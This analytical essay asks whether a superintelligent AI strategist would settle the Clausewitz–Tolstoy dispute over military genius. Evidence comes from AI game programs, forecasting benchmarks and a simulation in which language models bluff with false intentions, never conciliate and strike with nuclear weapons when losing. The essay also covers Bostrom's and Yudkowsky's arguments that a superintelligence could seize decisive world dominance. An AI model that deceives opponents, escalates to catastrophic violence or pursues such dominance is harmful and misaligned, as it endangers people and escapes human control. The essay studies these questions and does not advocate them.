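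Tolstoy could use the calculation to argue that a general's final success or failure is poor evidence of his talent, and that historians invent causes when they attribute the seven perfect records to genius and the thirteen failures to its absence. But the calculation does not show that talent makes no difference, because a commander with even odds would survive twenty gambles only about once in a million attempts.

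The number of gambles matters as much as skill at winning them. Raising the chance of success in each gamble from 95 to 97 per cent would increase the commander's chance of surviving twenty gambles from 36 to 54 per cent. Stopping after five would give him a 77 per cent chance without any improvement in skill. This favours Clausewitz's demand that a supreme commander also be a statesman, since it takes political judgment to see when to make peace instead of gambling again.

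## What a superintelligent strategist would show

Napoleon's campaigns cannot settle the dispute, because the effect of his judgment cannot be separated from the effects of his reputation and his choice of troops. A *superintelligent strategist*, a hypothetical AI that plans and directs conflict far better than any human commander or staff, would allow a cleaner test. A government could give it an ordinary army and compare its results with those of an ordinary general commanding the same troops. "Better" has to refer here to the quality of its decisions given what it could have known, because defining it as winning more often would assume that Tolstoy is wrong.

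What Clausewitz calls friction comes from the commander, the people who carry out his orders, missing information, an enemy who reacts, and chance. More intelligence would not affect all of these equally.

| Source of friction | Effect of more intelligence | What a machine would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's fear, fatigue and slow thinking | Removes most of it | Resolution |
| Missing information | Reduces it | Coup d'oeil |
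| An enemy who reacts | Reduces it, mostly where the rules are fixed | Insight into the opponent, and statesmanship |
| Chance | Leaves it | Presence of mind, and a sense of when to stop |
| Execution by others | Reduces it somewhat | The power to revive tired men's will |

### The commander's own limits

A machine has no body to protect and does not get tired, so it would not need the courage and toughness that Clausewitz requires. It would also think faster. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several possible plans for a military staff, which speeds up the work and reduces the commander's workload. Faster thinking would have helped Napoleon only a little at Borodino, though, because his orders went out of date mainly while adjutants were riding and troops were marching.

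Machines do not automatically have resolution. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false. Before choosing, each model had to write an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the other side's move. To imitate the fog of war, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

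Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. When the scenario set a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the reversal.

In one of the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". This closely resembles Clausewitz's description of clever men who understand a problem thoroughly but cannot make up their minds. What a model writes about itself may not be the real cause of its choices, but GPT-5.2's behaviour matched what it wrote. It kept showing restraint to opponents who took advantage of it, so a machine can be irresolute without being afraid.

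Eight of the thirty options were conciliatory, but no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing badly. Two games ended on the final turn with a nuclear strike by a side that would otherwise have lost, much as Napoleon sent in the Guard at Waterloo when he had nothing left to lose. Clausewitz wanted a supreme commander to be a statesman too, and by that standard all three models did poorly. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than American national security experts in a simulated crisis with China.

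The simulation had no troops to feed or exhaust, and the models played only against one another. A win shows that a model was better than its rival at this game, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do against an experienced human leader.

### Missing information

Prince Andrei thought that because nobody can know the conditions of a battle, nobody can have a genius for winning one. The best evidence against the general form of this argument now comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges forty pieces of different ranks. A player learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights one of his own. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Researchers on a large industrial project, published in 2022, spent millions of dollars on computing, but the best humans still played better than their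 program.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Ataraxos, that has overtaken them. One part learned the game from scratch by playing against itself and increasingly favoring moves that led to wins. Another part learned from those games to guess the hidden pieces from what a player can see. During a match, Ataraxos samples many plausible arrangements of the enemy's pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each, and adjusts its choice based on the results. This is a slower, mechanical version of the calculation of probabilities that Clausewitz said a genius makes in an instant.

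Ataraxos played twenty games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and held first place in the rankings for over 600 weeks. It won fifteen, drew four and lost one. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Its training cost a few thousand dollars.

These results show that one player can be consistently better than another even when both are mostly guessing. According to Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, margins between the best Stratego players are very small because everyone has to take risks. But the game rewards much more skill than any human had, so the small margins did not show that the top players had reached the limit of skill and that luck decided the rest. Likewise, if studies find that most competent generals do about equally well, this may only mean that all of them are far from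 the best possible play.

Stratego leaves out most of what Tolstoy thought important. The pieces need no food, obey at once and never lose heart, so a high-ranking piece always beats a lower one, apart from a few special cases. The rules are fixed, so Ataraxos could practise in a simulator that runs through millions of positions a second. Sokota and colleagues say their method is practical for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Nobody has one for war, and a machine trained in a simulator that left out the spirit of the troops, which Tolstoy called x, would learn to win a war in which that spirit played no part.

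Forecasting has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The questions come from the real world, where nobody knows all the rules, but the forecaster doesn't have to act on the answers. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, many of which need judgment about one-off events.

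The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are competing against old forecasts. This is a fair criticism, but a live competition against people gives almost the same answer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by about 20 points. Humans still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, though they had taken nine of the top ten the season before.

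de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a useful witness because he changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, and he thought they were close. (He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he is not disinterested.)

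A general mostly needs another kind of forecast, about the effects of his own actions. Before Austerlitz, for example, Napoleon had to judge what the Allies would do if he abandoned the heights. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the remaining challenges.

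War also corrupts information. Brenner (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that the data needed to avoid surprise is often unavailable because of secrecy, legal limits and deliberate deception, including deception by the enemy's own AI. He expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise. A superintelligent strategist would learn more from false and scattered reports than Kutuzov's staff did, but it would still be limited by missing reports.

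### An enemy who reacts

Clausewitz thought that generalship differs from sculpture because a general's material fights back. Niemeijer had every chance to fight back against Ataraxos. The researchers told him that it would not change its strategy during the series, and gave him time between games to look for weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, another world champion, thought this was a large handicap for the machine.

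Ataraxos could survive it because good play in such games is partly random. Suppose an attacker can take either of two mountain passes, and gets through only if the defender has guarded the other one. An attacker who chooses by tossing a coin will get through half the time, however clever the defender is, even one who knows about the coin. So Andrei is right that nobody can always foresee the enemy's intentions, but a strategist can plan for this and even exploit it.

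The same reasoning limits a superintelligence, however. A defender who tosses a coin will stop it half the time, and it can do better only by changing the situation, for example by finding a third pass. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives an idea of how often the weaker side can still win. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information and long-range planning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, so it lost about a quarter of its games to one and about a third to the other.

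Earlier programs had shown that machines can surprise an opponent as well as outcalculate him. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champion players with very large bets that were not then part of expert play. Napoleon surprised the Allies in a comparable way at Austerlitz by pretending to be weak.

Payne's models did worse when their opponents changed their behavior. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and the others learned to discount its threats. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini once wrote that this pattern of overstated threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast something milder and lost. Napoleon made much the same mistake in 1812, when he misread Alexander after reading him very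 well in 1805.

A real enemy can also do things the game does not provide for. The Russians abandoned Moscow in 1812, and the Allies agreed in 1813 to avoid battle with Napoleon himself. An enemy might cut a machine strategist's power or communications. More intelligence would help the machine anticipate such moves, but nobody could give it a complete list to practise on.

### Chance

Some outcomes do not depend on anything a strategist could find out, so greater intelligence would not make them more predictable. Football gives a rough measure of how much uncertainty can remain after skilled people and machines have made their best forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast the 104 matches of a tournament. The study used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. Always giving a win, a draw and a loss equal chances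 would score 0.667. With access to current information two hours before kick-off, the best model scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498.

The two scores are similar and both far from zero, and the simplest explanation is that most of the remaining error is chance. But the model was able to look things up, perhaps including earlier odds, so its agreement with the bookmakers is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Stratego is also a reason not to assume that the best current players have reached the limit.

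A strategist can still choose how much to expose to chance. It can keep a reserve, allow extra time for a march, or make peace rather than take another gamble it would probably win. Clausewitz's better traveller likewise cannot supply the horses, so he plans for bad ones.

### Other people

Tolstoy's argument depends on the men in the ranks. A strategist with human soldiers has to get them to march and fight, and more intelligence would help with only part of this.

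A superintelligent strategist should at least write better orders. It could work out a separate order for every company and send it immediately, whereas Weyrother needed more than an hour to read his plan to a few generals. Current language models are not reliable at this work by themselves. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers of US Army Northern Command, in which the models lacked dependable calculation, real geographical reasoning and reliable long-term memory. Clausewitz's sense of locality, the ability to keep a map of the country in one's head, is hard for them too. Ordinary mapping and calculating software can supply much of what they lack, so this weakness looks temporary.

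The harder part is the men's will. A machine could speak personally to a hundred thousand exhausted soldiers at once, which no general could ever do, but they might not care what it said. The best captains in the American Civil War seem to have led from the front, which a machine that risks nothing cannot do. But Frederick's soldiers thought their king infallible, and an army might come to believe the same of a machine that had never lost.

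The strategist might instead replace the soldiers with machines. According to Georgia Tech, where the political scientist Jon Lindsay studies AI in war, many policymakers assume that automated systems could do this. Machines under the strategist's direct control would not panic or resent the strategist. Friction would remain, because they would still run out of fuel, break down and get stuck in mud, and an enemy could jam their signals. But the strategist would no longer have to overcome the "inertia of the mass", which Clausewitz considered a general's heaviest burden, or depend on Tolstoy's lad who shouts "Hurrah!"

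### Would the advantage be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than humans could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world. He lists strategy among the abilities it might have, along with hacking, technological research, economic productivity, manipulating people and improving its own intelligence. He also notes that people who try to seize power have to worry about rivals on their own side. A machine that works through copies of itself would have this problem much less, which is another way it could escape the friction that other people cause.

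Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, press the argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare humanity to a person playing a strong chess program. He cannot predict its moves, or he could play as well as it does, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. Prince Andrei's objections to comparing war with chess apply here, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer some of them. Both sides know all the rules of chess, whereas in the real world the more intelligent side may discover rules that the other does not know exist, as the Aztecs did not know about guns. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a gap in intelligence to matter more in the real world than in chess.

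This argument is mostly about technology. If a superintelligence won with a weapon that nobody else could build, its victory would no more prove the existence of military genius, in Clausewitz's sense, than a victory won with machine guns does.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, deny that a machine would have much advantage in strategy. They grant that AI will surpass humans in many skills, but argue that these skills help less as the time horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage then shrinks until neither does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think large human affairs are unpredictable in the same way, so an elaborate long-term strategy would soon work little better than good common sense. They ask the reader to imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI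 and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and do not expect the first to win easily. Comparing two such companies would be a good way to measure the commander effect, since only the person or machine in charge differs.

Barak and Edelman cite tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 above and members of parliament about 0.7. If mental power alone made people good at long-term decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top. Clausewitz would have welcomed these figures, since he thought the best generals hardly ever came from the most learned officers. But companies and voters also choose leaders for ambition, trust and connections. The figures also cover only the narrow range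 of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

The claim about long horizons is well supported for prediction. *Long range subjective probability*, an article on forecasting, reports that many scholars expect predictability to fall, often steeply, as noise builds up over time. It contrasts radical sceptics with moderate meliorists, who think that some skill survives. But a general can win a war without predicting how it will end, by making a good decision this week, seeing what happens, and making another.

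A simple model shows when skill outweighs accident. Suppose that each decision gives the better strategist an average gain of one unit, while accidents typically move the balance by five units either way. If gains and losses simply add up, the strategist's average lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the accidents partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. But if every lead or setback grows by half before the next decision, as when a beaten army loses heart, the first few accidents outweigh everything that follows.

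| Number of decisions | Chance of being ahead if gains and losses add up | Chance of being ahead if they snowball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 25 | 84% | 67% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% |

In both columns, no one can predict in detail how a long war will go, yet in the first the better strategist almost always wins. Barak and Edelman's conclusion therefore depends on real wars resembling the second column, and their evidence about forecasting does not show that they do. Real wars have been of both kinds. In 1806 Prussia lost two battles on one day and collapsed within weeks. In 1813 the Allies lost heavily at Dresden, brought up more men and carried on. Reserves, allies and political will decide whether a country can survive early bad luck for long enough that skill affects the outcome.

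A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that the machine needs only one kind of strategy that humans cannot match. Some of their premises are also dated. They wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved little outside games, but de Neufville notes that language models have since solved important open problems in mathematics. This does not undermine their main point, because a grand strategy, unlike a proof, cannot be checked when it is finished.

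In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect AI to have profound effects, but think human limits are severe enough in only a few real-world tasks for it to leave people far behind, as it has in chess. They think good human forecasters are already close to the *irreducible error*, the uncertainty that would remain however well anyone used the available information.

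The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misunderstands what they mean by human ability, which includes training and tools such as AI. They add that more computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. A critical essay on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), says that events have already disproved the two predictions or soon will.

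The latest forecasting results do not settle the question, because the bots have only just drawn level. They closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, then gained only one more between spring and summer 2026, which is too small a change to mean much. If they stay level for several more seasons while the models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about the limit. If they pull well ahead, forecasting will have turned out like Stratego. Persuasion matters at least as much to this argument. If the spirit of an army decides battles, a machine that could persuade an enemy's soldiers to go home could win without being good at anything else.

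### Can a machine have a commander's judgment?

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay open *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) by quoting Clausewitz's passage on the scaffolding of rules. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, and "judgment" to mean deciding which action best serves one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the things that go with it, as cheap printing raised the value of being able to read. They conclude that relying more on AI will make the human element in war more important, and they expect AI to bring plenty of uncertainty and organisational friction of its own.

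Their division helps to separate the two parts of coup d'oeil, seeing the situation and choosing the right course. Ataraxos does both, but only because the rules of Stratego define what counts as winning. In 1812 Napoleon could not have learned from any prediction whether the chance of a peace with Alexander was worth the risk to his army. Someone has to decide what the war is for, and Goldfarb and Lindsay have a strong case that a better forecast cannot replace that decision.

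Their argument is weaker if they mean that machines cannot judge. Payne's models constantly weighed territory against the risk of nuclear war. They did it badly in some ways, but training might correct that. Clausewitz's scaffolding is also a poor objection, because he was attacking systems of written rules, and Ataraxos has no written rules of strategy. It learned from play, and like Clausewitz's seasoned officer, it cannot fully explain why it rejects a move.

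Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most fundamental objection in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command requires abduction while machine learning is inductive, and that more data or computing power will not change this. Induction generalises from past cases, as when a general expects an attack at dawn because the last ten came at dawn. Abduction looks for the best explanation of incomplete and puzzling evidence, as when the general tries to work out why the enemy has just given up a good hill.

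Weyrother's failure at Austerlitz illustrates their point about command well. He accepted the obvious explanation for what the French were doing, which was that they were afraid, but Napoleon was acting that way to make him think so.

But Hunter and Bowen's account of machine learning is too narrow. *AI Finds A Way* answers a similar doubt by arguing that training by reward favours whatever works, so such systems find strategies that no human has used. Ataraxos learned Stratego without studying human games. When it infers from an opponent's moves which piece is probably which, it is looking for the explanation that best fits the evidence. In Stratego, though, all the possible explanations are known in advance, while a general may have to think of one that has never occurred to anybody. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, which also takes new ideas, so it is hard to maintain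 that machine learning cannot produce them. It remains unknown whether a machine would produce the right idea in the middle of a battle, from false reports and with no second chance.

### What would vindicate each author

The test would have to change only the commander. The machine would command ordinary troops with ordinary weapons, and it would be compared with good human generals who had the same forces and the same AI staff to do their calculations. Researchers would also have to measure the troops' spirit beforehand. Nobody should start a war to run such a test, but large field exercises with real units could come fairly close, although the soldiers in them would not be afraid of dying.

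If the machine won repeatedly under these conditions, Clausewitz would be right on the main point, that commanders affect results. A few victories would not be enough, since he judged genius by the average result. If opposing generals would otherwise win half the time, a strategist that won 85 per cent of its battles would make the effect clear within about a dozen. One that won 60 per cent would need roughly 150, more than Napoleon fought in his life. Commanders could therefore have a small effect in every war without it being detectable in any single one. Clausewitz would also be partly wrong about the cause, because the machine would have won without the courage, ambition and strong feelings he thought every great general needed.

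Tolstoy would be right if the machine made clearly better decisions than human generals and the results stayed the same. Critics would have to judge the decisions by Clausewitz's own method, from what the machine could have known, and find that it foresaw more and chose more sensibly. Yet the side that started with the higher spirit would still win the battles, and most of the machine's excellent orders would arrive too late or go to men who could not carry them out. This would confirm Tolstoy's view more strongly than anything in 1812, where a reader can always reply that Napoleon blundered.

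The machine might win by speaking to its own soldiers or the enemy's and changing their spirit. Clausewitz and Tolstoy could then each cite the result as support. Tolstoy would have been right that spirit decides battles, but wrong that a commander can only voice what the men already feel.

If the machine won by replacing the soldiers with machines that it controlled, its victory would provide little evidence about whether Clausewitz or Tolstoy was right about Napoleon. Tolstoy's commander gives orders, but the men who do the stabbing and burning may not obey them. A strategist that moved every weapon itself would be both the commander and the ranks. The frightened boy Andrei describes could not start a rout, and a battalion could not beat a division through better morale.
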